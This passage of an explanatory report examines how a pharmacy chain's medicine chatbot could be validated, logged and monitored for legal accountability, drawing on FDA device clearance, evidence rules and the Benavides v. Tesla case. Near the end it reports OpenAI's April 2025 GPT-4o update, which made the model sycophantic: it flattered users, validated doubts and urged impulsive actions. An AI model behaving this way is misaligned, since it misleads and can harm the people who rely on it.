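Health care providers and manufacturers may also disagree about who is responsible. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that provider groups want the FDA to hold technology companies responsible for safety and performance, because those companies are best equipped to evaluate their tools. The pharmacy chain could make that argument about the model it rents, but less easily about the instructions and leaflets it added.

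More than 100 comments on an earlier FDA request about monitoring AI devices were similarly split. Healthcare Dive reports that patients wanted stronger reporting after release, medical groups wanted manufacturers to do the reporting, and device companies wanted the FDA to rely on its existing rules.

### The first clearance of a device built on a language model

In June 2026, UpDoc announced what it described as the first FDA-cleared AI platform in which patients talk to a large language model. The software helps adults with type 2 diabetes adjust their insulin. HLTH's *UpDoc Debuts First FDA-Cleared Patient-Facing Clinical LLM for Insulin Management* (2026) links the announcement to a December 2025 clearance.

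Whether this was the first such clearance is open to dispute. A spokesperson for the US health department told MedTech Dive in September 2026 that the FDA had not yet authorised any device that uses generative AI. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for UpDoc refers only to a "Conversation Service" and never mentions a language model. Perhaps the department does not count a product whose model handles only the conversation, but it did not say so.

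A 510(k) clearance means that the FDA considers a new device substantially equivalent to one already on the market. In this case, the older device was d-Nav, another program that calculates insulin doses. In the decision summary, the entries for non-clinical performance and clinical studies both read "Not applicable". The FDA instead relied on software documentation, including tests and a risk analysis, and on studies of whether patients and health professionals could use the product safely. The summary does not include the number of participants or an error rate for the conversations.

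That evidence makes more sense once the limits on the model are clear. Patients can report their blood sugar, meals, insulin doses and symptoms by voice or chat. The software then calculates the next dose solely from a protocol set by the patient's own health care provider. FDA (2025), the clearance letter with UpDoc's own summary attached, describes several other restrictions:

- By default, the software can't change a dose by more than 20 percent at a time unless the provider sets a different limit.
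- If a patient reports a symptom that the protocol doesn't cover, the software locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention.
- It records symptoms but does not interpret or diagnose them.

Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* calls this design "conversation on the outside" with a fixed clinical protocol inside.

The pharmacy chain could copy that design. Its model would ask for the medicine and the patient's age and weight, and ordinary software would look up the dose. The chain could then check the dose table completely, and most of the remaining risk would come from the model misinterpreting what customers write. If a parent wrote that a child weighs 22 pounds and the model recorded 22 kilograms, the software would work as designed but return 2.2 times the right dose. The chain would still need to measure how often such mistakes occur, but they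 are easier to define and grade than mistakes in free-form advice. Because this design is feasible, a customer's lawyer could ask why the chain didn't use it if the chain chose another.

### Predetermined change control plans

A manufacturer normally needs a new FDA clearance for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness, unless the change is covered by a predetermined change control plan. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, the tests for each and the results it will require. The FDA reviews the plan with the device, and the manufacturer can then make those changes without a new clearance. If it departs from the plan in a way that could significantly affect safety, it needs a new clearance, and selling the device without one is illegal.

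UpDoc's plan covers changes such as new insulin products, different default settings, additional languages and new ways to enter data. The software must pass every automated test after each change. Data from a new source must exactly match what a patient would have entered by hand, and the dosing calculation must remain deterministic. None of the listed categories explicitly includes replacing the language model.

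Requiring a perfect score works for ordinary software but causes trouble with a nondeterministic model. If a chatbot passes each of 1,000 independent tests 99.9 percent of the time, it will pass them all only 37 percent of the time. Employees would soon learn to rerun the tests until it did. The chain should reserve the perfect score for the deterministic parts and use a statistical limit for the rest. Its own plan might begin like this:

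| Change | Test before release |
|---|---|
| New entry in the dose table | A pharmacist checks the entry, and software compares every dose with the label |
| New version of the model | Full performance qualification, with the same failure limit and a fresh check of the grader |
| Answers in Spanish | A separate sample of Spanish conversations, with its own failure limit |
| Advice on prescription-only medicines | Not allowed under the plan, so it needs a new risk analysis and validation |

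If the chain followed such a plan, the record would be good evidence that it didn't lower its standards to release an update. As with any internal policy, ignoring the plan would give the customer's lawyer evidence against the chain.

### Where the comparison fails

UpDoc treats one disease in adults whose health care providers have set up the software, whereas the pharmacy chatbot takes questions from anyone about any medicine. The narrower use lets UpDoc list the permitted insulins and stop when a patient reports an unfamiliar symptom. The pharmacy chain can't list everything its customers might mention, but it could limit the chatbot to common medicines for adults and send other questions to a pharmacist. This would make the chatbot's validation more convincing, though the chatbot would help fewer people.

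The chain's evidence also lacks an outside reviewer. FDA staff read UpDoc's documentation and approved its change plan, but the managers who want to launch the chain may also be the ones who approve its validation file. The file has no special legal status either.

Even FDA review doesn't always protect a manufacturer from lawsuits. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court let a patient sue over a pacemaker that had gone through the 510(k) process, partly because that process focuses on equivalence to older devices instead of safety. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), it held that the FDA's much more demanding premarket approval blocks many state-law claims. A chain that only imitates device validation can't expect more legal protection than UpDoc would get from its clearance.

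Clinical studies are the hardest part to copy. To show directly that fewer than 1 conversation in 5 million leads to an injury, the chain would have to follow up about 15 million conversations, or 15 months of traffic, and find no injuries. Many customers would not reply. A device company may accept the cost of a large study to enter a market, but a free chatbot on a pharmacy website earns little. Under the Hand formula, reasonable care probably doesn't require a study on that scale.

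A shadow deployment is much cheaper. If pharmacists spent one extra minute comparing each of 10,000 draft answers with their own replies, the work would take about 167 hours and cost under $12,000 at $70 an hour. The chain would therefore have difficulty arguing that it couldn't afford any clinical confirmation.

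## Logs, and what follows when records are missing

Validation tests show how the chatbot behaved before launch. If a customer who was hurt in June sues over one answer, the parties first have to establish what that answer was. The customer may have a screenshot, or only a memory of reading "two tablets every two hours". If the pharmacy chain kept a log (an automatic record of what the system received, did and returned), it can look up the answer.

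### What to record for one answer

To explain a single answer, the chain needs a record of everything that could have changed it.

| What to record | What it can explain about a dangerous dose |
|---|---|
| The customer's messages and the full answer | What the customer asked and then read |
| Date and time | Whether the answer came before the injury, and which version was running |
| Model version | Whether the developer had replaced the model since the last test |
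| System prompt, the chain's standing instructions to the model | Whether an edit had removed the rule about infants |
| Settings and seed | Whether an engineer had raised the temperature |
| Retrieved documents | Whether the model read the leaflet for the drops or for the syrup |
| Tool calls and their results | Whether a calculator received the child's weight in pounds or kilograms |
| Filter decisions | Whether the dose filter checked the answer, and what it found |

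The chain should store the model's draft as well as the text on the customer's screen, because the filter may have changed it. It should also record when an expected step does not happen. CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a draft European standard on logging, counts the absence of an expected change as an event. Suppose the log for the June answer shows that the model had the right leaflet but wrote the wrong dose, and that the filter timed out. The error came from the model, but it reached the customer because the chain was set up to send answers unchecked when the filter was slow. If the log had no line for the filter, nobody could tell whether the filter had missed the error or never run.

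The cost of storage is not a good excuse for keeping no log. If each record takes 20 kilobytes, with leaflets and instructions stored once and referred to by number, a million conversations a month would take 20 gigabytes. Three years of records would take 720 gigabytes and cost under $20 a month to store, at about two cents per gigabyte per month.

### Why a replay may give a different answer

With all these fields, an engineer can send the same input to the same version of the model with the same settings. The answer may still differ because of batching and hardware, even with a fixed seed. In Thinking Machines Lab's experiment, 8 of 1,000 identical requests produced a particular wording. At that rate, an investigator who replays the request 100 times has a 45 percent chance of never seeing that wording.

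A safe answer on replay is therefore poor evidence that the customer invented the dangerous one, and a dangerous answer on replay doesn't prove that the customer received it. The stored output is the evidence of what the chatbot told the customer, and the other log fields help to explain why.

Replaying a conversation many times is more useful than replaying it once. Suppose the chain replays the June conversation 10,000 times with the leaflet that the chatbot retrieved and gets 300 dangerous doses, then repeats the test with a corrected leaflet and gets two. The old leaflet was probably the main cause, and the chain can estimate how much a corrected one would have reduced the risk. It can run this experiment only while the developer still offers the version of the model used in June.

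### Showing that nobody changed the log

The customer's lawyer may suspect that the chain edited the log after the injury. The chain can answer this with a hash, a short code that a program calculates from a record. Changing even one character of the record gives a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to write a second record with the same code. If $r_i$ is the $i$th record and $H$ the hash function, the chain stores

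$$h_i = H(h_{i-1}, r_i),$$

so each code depends on the one before it. If an employee changed the 500th record, its code and every later one would no longer match.

An employee who controlled the whole log could change a record and recalculate all the later codes. To make such changes detectable, the chain can send the latest code to an outside timestamping service every night. Any later change to that day's records would then conflict with a code that the chain can't alter. Engineers call such a log tamper-evident, since it reveals changes but doesn't stop them. It also can't show that a record was accurate or complete when the system wrote it.

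Hashes can also make a log easier to use in court. Since December 2017, Federal Rule of Evidence 902 has let a qualified person certify in writing that a system produces accurate records, or that a copy matches the original. Courts often accept a hash as evidence that a copy matches. The other side can still challenge the certificate.

### What the chain can't log

Because the chain rents its model, it can't log the batching or hardware behind an answer. It also may not see the model's full reasoning, the developer's safety filters or a small update made without changing the version name. Some developers return a code identifying the configuration along with each answer, and the chain should store that code.

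The chain depends on its contract for the rest. It can ask the developer for a fixed model version, notice of changes, and a promise to preserve records when an injury comes to light. Preservation has to start quickly because a developer may delete its own copies within weeks. The customer can sue the developer or subpoena its records, but neither step recovers deleted data.

A contractual right to the developer's records can oblige the chain to produce them in a lawsuit. American courts require a party to produce documents within its control, and many treat a legal right to obtain a document as control. The chain may then have to ask the developer for the records and make sure the developer doesn't delete them. Having the right is still better than having to tell a jury that the chain never arranged to find out which model its customers were using.

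### Logging rules in the EU and Colorado

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people identify dangerous situations and substantial modifications, monitor the system after its release and oversee its operation. Article 19 requires providers, the firms that place a system on the market or put it into service under their own name, to keep the logs they control. Article 26(6) requires the same of deployers.

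Both must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless another law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. The EU has delayed the rules for high-risk systems. The pharmacy chatbot would probably be high-risk only if it counted as a medical device that needs an outside assessment.

Six months is much shorter than the time customers have to sue. An injured person in England generally has three years, and many American states allow two or three. A chain that deleted every log after six months could comply with the Act and still have no record of the answer when the claim arrived.

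Article 12 lists specific contents only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. For everything else, firms will probably turn to two technical standards:

- ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* describes ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard that sets out common capabilities, requirements and an information model for logging. A firm is meant to use it alongside a risk-management system.
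- prEN 18229-1, the draft from CEN, the European standards body, connects that technical work to the AI Act.

*Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June that the international text had reached its final draft and the European one had gone out for comment, but neither was finished. CEN plans to publish the European standard at the end of May 2027. If the EU then cites it in its Official Journal, a firm that follows the standard will be presumed to meet the matching requirements of the Act.

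Under the European draft, the provider decides how much traceability a system needs, based on the harm it could do. If the harm is irreversible, the provider must keep logs until the harm could be identified and attributed. This suits the pharmacy chain better than a fixed six months, because a patient may take some time to connect liver damage with the chatbot. VDE, a German engineering association, notes that the draft separates changes inside a system, such as a fall in performance, from changes in its users or surroundings. A sudden rise in questions to the chatbot about infants would be a change of the second kind.

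An expert could cite the draft to show that detailed logging was feasible in 2026. The draft is weak evidence of what the industry had agreed on, since its cover carries a warning not to call it a European Standard.

Colorado requires a longer period than the AI Act's minimum. SB 26-189, the 2026 law that replaced the state's earlier AI statute, requires firms to keep records for three years if their automated systems influence decisions on matters such as jobs, loans and health care. A chatbot that only answers questions about doses may not be making that kind of decision. But three years is closer to the time limit for a lawsuit, so it is a sensible starting point for the chain too.

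### Records under the EU's product liability rules

Records of care are no defence under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, because it imposes strict liability, but they are still useful for other questions.

| Record | In a negligence claim | Under the directive |
|---|---|---|
| Log of the answer | What the chatbot told the customer | The same, and whether the answer reveals a defect |
| Signed weekly reviews by a pharmacist | Whether the chain took care | No defence, however good the reviews were |
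| Measured failure rate | Whether it was reasonable to launch | How safe the chatbot was, compared with what people are entitled to expect |
| Dated search of research on dosing errors | What a reasonable firm would have known | Whether anyone could have discovered the defect |

Under Article 9, a customer who presents enough facts and evidence to make a claim plausible can ask the court to order disclosure. The defendant must then hand over the relevant evidence at its disposal, limited to what is necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets. It can also require the defendant to present the evidence in an understandable form, so a large volume of raw logs might not be enough.

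The customer still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but Article 10 makes this easier. The court must presume a defect if the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that type of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. It must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove and the customer shows that they are likely. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

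Lawyers will probably argue about whether Article 9 covers deleted logs. It applies to evidence at the defendant's disposal, and the chain could reply that a log it deleted under its ordinary policy no longer qualifies. Even if the court accepts this, the customer can rely on the other presumptions, and the chain would have to rebut them without the log.

Article 11 gives the manufacturer a defence if the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The defence depends on the most advanced knowledge available, not on what the chain knew. Researchers have written about wrong medical answers from chatbots for years, so the chain could hardly use the defence for a dangerous dose. The directive also lets member states keep or introduce exceptions to this defence in some circumstances.

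The chain may have a better argument at an earlier stage, which is that bad advice does not make a product defective. In *VI v KRONE-Verlag* (2021), the EU's highest court held that a newspaper was not a defective product under the 1985 rules even though it printed a column advising readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. The new directive covers software but still excludes mere information. The customer would answer that a chatbot is software that failed to work safely. That seems more persuasive because the chatbot itself generated the advice. No court has settled the point under the new rules.

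Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Germany's government approved a bill in December 2025. A private person generally can't enforce a directive directly against a company, so in a country that misses the deadline, customers would rely on existing national law. Courts there would interpret that law in line with the directive as far as they could. The United Kingdom has kept its own law, which is based on the 1985 rules.

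### Lost evidence in American courts

Federal courts deal with lost electronic records under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. The rule applies only if a party had to preserve the records for a current or expected lawsuit, the records were lost because the party didn't take reasonable steps to preserve them, and further discovery can't restore or replace them.

The consequences of losing records depend on intent. The U.S. District Court for the District of Nevada explained in *Lopez v. Cardenas Markets, LLC* (2023) that a judge who finds that the loss harmed the other side may order measures "no greater than necessary to cure the prejudice", such as letting the jury hear how the record disappeared. The judge must find that the party that lost the record intended to deprive the other side of the information before presuming that it was unfavourable, telling the jury to do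 so, or deciding the whole case against that party.

Intent is hard to prove. In *Collins v. AutoZone, Inc.*, in the same court, the judge found after a hearing that the company had failed to preserve evidence and that this had harmed the plaintiff, but did not find that the company had meant to deprive the plaintiff of the information.

Suppose the chain deletes every conversation after 30 days, and a customer receives a dangerous dose on 10 June. If the customer's lawyer writes on 1 July, the chain has nine days to stop the automatic deletion. If it forgets, the judge can order measures to repair the harm that losing the log does to the customer's case. If a manager reads the letter and lets the deletion proceed to get rid of the answer, the judge may tell the jury to presume that the log was unfavorable to the chain. If the letter arrives in September, the log is already gone, and the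 chain has probably broken no rule unless an earlier complaint had warned it.

State courts have their own rules, and some are more willing to punish the careless loss of records. Even if a chain avoids sanctions, it still can't show what its chatbot wrote, so the customer's account may be the only evidence.

### Benavides v. Tesla

In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a driver-assistance case that reached a jury in 2025, a dispute about records became part of the trial. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla with Autopilot on in Key Largo, Florida, and bent down to look for a dropped phone. The car ran through a junction at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injuring Dillon Angulo.

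After a crash, a Tesla normally sends the company a package of data called a snapshot, which engineers can turn into a video of what the car detected and planned. The plaintiffs asked for the data in May 2023. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025), Tesla reported that it had searched its indexes for the ID numbers of the car's computer and the trip. It found no match and concluded that the car had never sent the snapshot.

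In August 2024, the plaintiffs obtained the car's computers from the Florida Highway Patrol. Their experts recovered the whole snapshot and discovered that the car had sent it to Tesla after the crash. Tesla had kept it on its servers since then. Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* that a hacker working with the plaintiffs found the key data within minutes.

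The plaintiffs accused Tesla of hiding the data and asked the judge to rule against the company without a trial, or at least to declare Autopilot defective. Tesla called the failure a reasonable mistake. Judge Beth Bloom found insufficient evidence of intent, but ordered Tesla to repay the plaintiffs the cost of retrieving the data. She considered the dispute under Rule 37(b), which covers disobeyed court orders. Rule 37(e) would have been a poor fit because the experts had recovered the missing evidence.

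Both sides then used the recovered video. It showed that the car detected a vehicle about 170 feet away and a pedestrian about 116 feet away. At 62 miles per hour, a car covers 170 feet in less than two seconds. The plaintiffs argued that the car should have warned McGee, and Tesla argued that an attentive driver would have had plenty of time.

Tesla's other records also helped the plaintiffs. In three months, its system recorded 23 "strikeouts" for inattentive driving by McGee. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla recorded this misuse without significantly restricting McGee's use of Autopilot (*Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions*, 2025).

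In August 2025, the jury found Tesla 33 percent responsible. Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports awards against it of $42.6 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. Only two strict liability claims went to trial, one for defective design and one for failure to warn, according to the court's pre-trial order in *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc*. The verdict therefore does not show that Tesla was negligent.

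Nobody can tell how much the missing data affected the jury. In a motion after the trial, Tesla (2025) complained that three witnesses had testified only about its handling of the data, and that the judge had let the plaintiffs argue that this evidence showed Tesla knew of a defect, despite ruling it irrelevant to punitive damages. Tesla has a reasonable point that its conduct after a crash can't have made the car defective, but jurors may distrust a company that can't find its own records. A source familiar with Tesla's thinking told Thadani and Siddiqui that the dispute over the data had probably influenced the verdict significantly.

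Judge Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. In July, the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) supported Tesla, arguing that no car sold in 2019 could have prevented the crash and that the punitive damages exceed limits in Florida law and the Constitution. The Chamber's page on *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending.

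A judge in a separate Florida case was harsher, finding in October 2025 that Tesla had acted "willfully or with contumacious and deliberate disregard" of two earlier orders to hand over documents, according to the order quoted in CleanTechnica (2025). Tesla did not produce the reports at issue until July 2025, almost two years after those orders, when it handed over 123,000 pages. The judge granted the plaintiffs' request for sanctions.

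A firm can therefore keep a record and still fail to produce it. The pharmacy chain should be able to find a conversation by its date, medicine or wording if the customer no longer has a reference number. It can test this every few months by picking ten old conversations at random and asking an employee to find them using only the details a customer might remember.

### Records that a firm never made

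Rule 37(e) covers information that a party had and then lost. It does not require anyone to create a log. A firm that chose in advance not to record its filter's decisions would therefore fall outside the rule, even if it made that choice to avoid creating evidence.

*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) proposes that, for AI agents, the developer or deployer that controls the recording should have to preserve tamper-evident records of prompts, tool calls, approvals, permissions and the state of the system. If the logs were missing, selective or self-serving, a court could treat this as evidence of defective design, infer that the missing records were unfavourable, or make the firm that controlled the logging prove its side of the case.

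The proposal puts the risk of missing records on whoever could have kept them at little expense. An injured customer can't install a log on the chain's server. The proposal also divides responsibility sensibly between the two firms, since the chain would answer for missing records of filter decisions and the developer for missing records of model versions.

But the proposal goes beyond current federal practice, at least for lost records, because it does not require intent. The proposal could punish a firm that left a field out of its logs for a good reason, such as protecting patients' privacy. Courts could reduce this problem by asking whether a reasonable firm would have recorded the missing item at the time. A reasonable firm running a pharmacy chatbot would clearly have recorded the full answer and the filter's decision, but probably not the developer's batch sizes. Until courts or legislators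 adopt such a rule, a jury in a negligence case can still consider poor logging as part of the chain's overall lack of care.

### Privacy law and promises to delete

After three years of complete logging, the pharmacy chain would hold 36 million chatbot conversations on matters as private as pregnancy, addiction and mental illness, often with enough detail to identify the writer. A thief or a careless employee could do serious harm with these records.

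The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires firms to collect no more personal data than they need and to keep it in identifiable form no longer than necessary. It gives health data extra protection. People can ask a firm to erase their data, but the firm may refuse to the extent that it needs the data to bring or defend a legal claim. This exception is a good reason to keep a conversation after a complaint, but a weaker one to keep every conversation for years in case somebody complains.

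American law is less uniform, but a firm that breaks its own promise to delete data can be liable for deceiving customers. In 2023, Amazon agreed to pay $25 million to settle US government claims that it had kept children's Alexa voice recordings too long and failed to honour parents' deletion requests. The pharmacy chain should not tell customers that it deletes conversations after 30 days if copies survive in its test data.

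A court can also override such a promise. In May 2025, a federal magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had asked it to delete. The New York Times and other publishers wanted the logs as evidence in their copyright lawsuits against OpenAI. OpenAI objected that the order conflicted with its privacy commitments, but the district judge upheld the order in June. OpenAI's duty to preserve new chats ended that September, but it had to keep the data it had already set aside.

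The order also covered some traffic from businesses that used OpenAI's models through its developer interface. An unrelated lawsuit against a vendor could therefore make a deployer break a promise to its customers. The chain can reduce this risk by asking the vendor not to store its conversations, but then it has to keep a complete log itself. In either case, its privacy notice should state that it may keep data when the law requires it.

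The chain can satisfy most of these demands by keeping different conversations for different periods. If a fifth of them concern doses, it could keep those for three years and the rest for six months, which would reduce the number held at a time from 36 million to about 12 million. It could store names and addresses separately and give each customer a reference number for finding the conversation later. When it deletes a conversation, it can keep the hash so that the rest of the tamper-evident log can still be checked. It should add a random code to each record before hashing and delete the code with the conversation, so that nobody can recover a short message by guessing.

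Three years may still be too short for questions about infants, because many places suspend the time limit for a child's claim until adulthood. But keeping those conversations for almost two decades would be hard to justify to a privacy regulator, so the chain may have to accept some risk of facing such a claim without a log. It should delete conversations under a written schedule, according to their subject and age, and never by whether the answer was right. If it kept the good answers and deleted the bad ones, the log would make the chatbot look safer than it was, and the customer's lawyer could use the deletions as evidence of intent.

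## Monitoring after release and handling changes to the model

A complete log prevents injuries only if somebody reads it. If the developer updates the model and the chatbot begins to state dangerous doses, the pharmacy chain's log will contain the errors from the first day, but the chain will learn of them only if its pharmacists check the log. They can't read a million conversations a month, so they read a sample.

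### What a random sample can detect

Suppose pharmacists review 2,000 randomly chosen conversations a month, which takes about 33 hours at a minute each. If the failure rate is 1 in 10,000, about 100 customers a month receive a dangerous dose, but the sample has an 18 percent chance of including at least one of those conversations (1 − 0.9999<sup>2000</sup>). At 1 in 1,000, the chance is 86 percent. Random review on this scale will probably detect a chatbot that has become much worse but miss one that fails at five times the chain's limit of 1 in 50,000.

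The chain can do better by drawing the sample only from the fifth of conversations that concern doses. If the overall failure rate is 1 in 10,000 and all the failures occur in those conversations, the chance of finding at least one rises from 18 to 63 percent.

Customers and software can also find failures, but their reports don't directly measure the failure rate.

| Source | What it can estimate | What it can't |
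|---|---|---|
| Random review | The overall failure rate, within wide limits | Rare failures, unless the sample is very large |
| Random review within risky topics | The failure rate for those topics | Failures in topics nobody thought risky |
| Complaints | Nothing directly, but they can reveal unexpected faults | The failure rate, since most customers never complain |
| Automated flags on every conversation | Changes from week to week | Failures that the software doesn't recognise |

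If 1 in 50 customers who receive a dangerous dose complains, 100 failures produce 2 complaints. A news story about chatbots could triple the number of complaints even if the chatbot hadn't changed.

Automated flags reveal a trend much better than random samples because they cover all the traffic. The chain's dose filter cuts failures from 1 in 10,000 conversations to 1 in 50,000, so it blocks about 80 dangerous answers a month and misses about 20. The number of blocked answers would usually vary by chance between about 62 and 98. If it rose to 160, the model would almost certainly have become worse, and the number of missed failures would probably have doubled too. A random sample of 2,000 would be very unlikely to show that change. But if the filter's dose table contained an error, the filter would not flag the resulting failures, so the chain needs both automated flags and random samples.

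### Alarm rules that check results as they arrive

Pharmacists' findings arrive every day, and managers will want to check them before the month ends. If they run an ordinary statistical test at each check, false alarms become more likely, because each test is another chance for random variation to look like a real problem. For typical measurements, testing ten times at the 5 percent level raises the overall chance of a false alarm to about 19 percent.

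Abraham Wald, a statistician who worked on American weapons testing during the Second World War, devised a test that allows a look after every result. The chain first chooses an acceptable failure rate, $p_0$, and an unacceptable one, $p_1$. After $n$ reviews with $k$ failures, it calculates how much more likely those results would be at the unacceptable rate:

$$R = \left(\frac{p_1}{p_0}\right)^{k}\left(\frac{1-p_1}{1-p_0}\right)^{n-k}.$$

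If $\alpha$ is the tolerable chance of a false alarm and $\beta$ the tolerable chance of clearing a bad chatbot, the chain raises the alarm when $R$ reaches $(1-\beta)/\alpha$ and clears the chatbot when $R$ falls to $\beta/(1-\alpha)$. It keeps reviewing while $R$ is between those values.

Suppose the acceptable rate is 1 in 10,000, the unacceptable rate is 1 in 1,000, $\alpha$ is 5 percent and $\beta$ is 10 percent. The alarm sounds if $R$ rises to 18, and the chatbot is cleared if $R$ falls to about 0.105. Each failure multiplies $R$ by 10, and each clean conversation multiplies it by about 0.9991. With no failures, about 2,500 reviews clear the chatbot. Two failures within the first 1,900 or so reviews raise the alarm. A single failure doesn't raise the alarm, but the chain then needs about 5,060 clean reviews in total to clear the chatbot.

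At 2,000 reviews a month, the test takes a little over a month on average to reach a decision about a chatbot with the unacceptable rate, and customers would receive about 1,000 dangerous doses in that time. The test also can't confirm that the chatbot meets the chain's real limit. Comparing a rate of 1 in 50,000 with a rate of 1 in 5,000 would take about 12,500 clean reviews, or more than six months.

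A long good record can also make Wald's test slow to detect a sudden deterioration. After 2,000 clean reviews, $R$ is about 0.165, and two failures in a row would raise it only to 16.5, just short of an alarm. A variant called CUSUM avoids this by resetting $R$ to 1 whenever it falls below 1. With the same alarm level, any two failures within about 1,900 reviews of each other raise the alarm, no matter how long the clean record before them. The drawback is that the chain should expect a false alarm about once every three years.

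As with acceptance sampling, a pharmacist should still investigate every confirmed dangerous dose, even when no alarm sounds.

### Records of the response

An alarm is evidence of reasonable care only if somebody acts on it. The chain should be able to show the jury a dated record like this:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Alarm | 2 June: pharmacists confirm a second dangerous dose within 1,400 reviews, both about drops for infants |
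| Decision | 2 June: send all questions about infants to a pharmacist until further notice |
| Person responsible | The head of pharmacy services, who has the authority to switch off the chatbot |
| Fix | 4 June: replace an outdated leaflet that gave the dose for a weaker syrup |
| Retest | 6 June: 3,000 new questions about infants, with no failures |
| Return to service | 8 June: the head of pharmacy services signs the approval |

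The chain should also record false alarms and decisions to do nothing, with the reasons. If the record contained only successful repairs, the customer's lawyer could ask what the chain left out. The person responsible needs the authority to act, since a pharmacist who can only email the software team might wait a week while the chatbot keeps answering.

### Drift and changes to the system

Monitoring data can be combined only while the system and its use stay much the same. If pharmacists find no failures in 24,000 conversations over a year, the upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 1 in 8,000. If the developer replaced the model after nine months, only the last 6,000 reviews concern the current version, and the bound for that version is about 1 in 2,000. The earlier reviews still give some reason for confidence, but an expert would have to explain why the new model should resemble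 the old one.

Drift, a change over time in the inputs or the model's behaviour, has the same effect. A change in inputs is easier to notice because software can sort every conversation by topic. The chatbot receives about 33,000 conversations a day, so if 1 percent concern infants, the daily count should be about 330, give or take 36. A rise to 1.2 percent would add about 67 conversations a day and could be noticeable within a day or two, whereas a change in the failure rate might take months to detect.

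Adding even one sentence to a prompt can affect the quality of a model's answers. In April 2026, Anthropic instructed Claude Code, its coding agent, to limit final responses to 100 words unless a task needed more detail. The change had passed several weeks of internal testing. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* reports that broader tests later showed a 3 percent drop on one evaluation, and the company removed the instruction four days after release. A similar instruction could lead the pharmacy chatbot to write "take two tablets" and leave out how long to wait before taking more.

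The same account describes a bug that repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning after a user returned to an idle session, although the model itself had not changed. The bug got past human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test, and Anthropic needed more than a week to find the cause.

#### Pinning, regression tests and staged release

Version pinning means asking the developer to keep supplying one fixed version of the model until the chain chooses to switch. The chain can then finish testing a new version before customers use it. But developers eventually retire old models, and the servers running a pinned model may still change.

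A regression test runs the new version on a fixed set of questions, including every question that has caused a failure before. One run of each isn't enough for a nondeterministic model. If a question still produces a dangerous dose 5 percent of the time, it will pass a single run 95 percent of the time. To rule out that rate at 95 percent confidence, the chain needs 59 consecutive runs without a dangerous dose. The chain also needs a fresh random sample to look for new faults.

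In a staged release, the chain gives the new version to a few customers first. If it serves 5 percent of them for a week, it handles about 11,700 conversations, of which about 2,300 concern doses. Pharmacists could read all the dose conversations in 39 hours. At a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, they would find about 12 failures, whereas about 233 would have occurred if every customer had used the new version that week. At 1 in 10,000, they would have a 69 percent chance of finding at least one. The old version serves everyone else that week, so the chain can compare the two versions without mistaking a change in what customers ask for a change in the model.

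The chain's change control plan should state which of these checks each change needs, including changes to leaflets and prompts.

### OpenAI's sycophancy update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic, or too eager to please. Besides flattering users, it validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

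A longer account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that before the launch the company had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone. One trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. Together, the changes weakened the main training signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

The update then went through the company's usual review. Results on fixed sets of questions generally looked good, and in an A/B test, the small share of users given the new version seemed to like it. None of the deployment tests specifically measured sycophancy. Some expert testers, who talk to each model before launch, reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, although several were more concerned about tone and style.

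OpenAI launched the new version because the numbers showed that users had responded well, despite testers' less favourable impressions. It later wrote that "this was the wrong call". The company watched early use over the weekend. Late on Sunday 27 April, it changed the system prompt to reduce the worst effects, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI promised to treat concerns about a model's behaviour as possible grounds for blocking a launch, even when those concerns rest on testers' impressions. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy and announce even subtle updates, and it planned an optional early trial for users willing to give feedback.

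The quick rollback would be good evidence of care after release. The decision to launch would be harder to defend, because the company had a warning and relied instead on users' approval, which shows only whether they like an answer. Users can like harmful answers. The pharmacy chain could make the same mistake if customers preferred a chatbot that states a dose at once to one that first asks for a child's weight. But a firm can't stop a launch every time one tester is uneasy. A reasonable response would be to ask the tester for examples, turn them into a test and delay the launch until the results arrive.

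### Anthropic's three infrastructure bugs

In August and early September 2025, three faults in Anthropic's infrastructure made some Claude models' answers worse. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025) describes the faults and explains why the company took so long to find them.

| Fault | Period | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | From 5 August, with a fix from 4 September | Some Sonnet 4 requests reached servers set up for much longer conversations |
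| A misconfigured server | 25 August to 2 September | Unlikely tokens became probable, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers |
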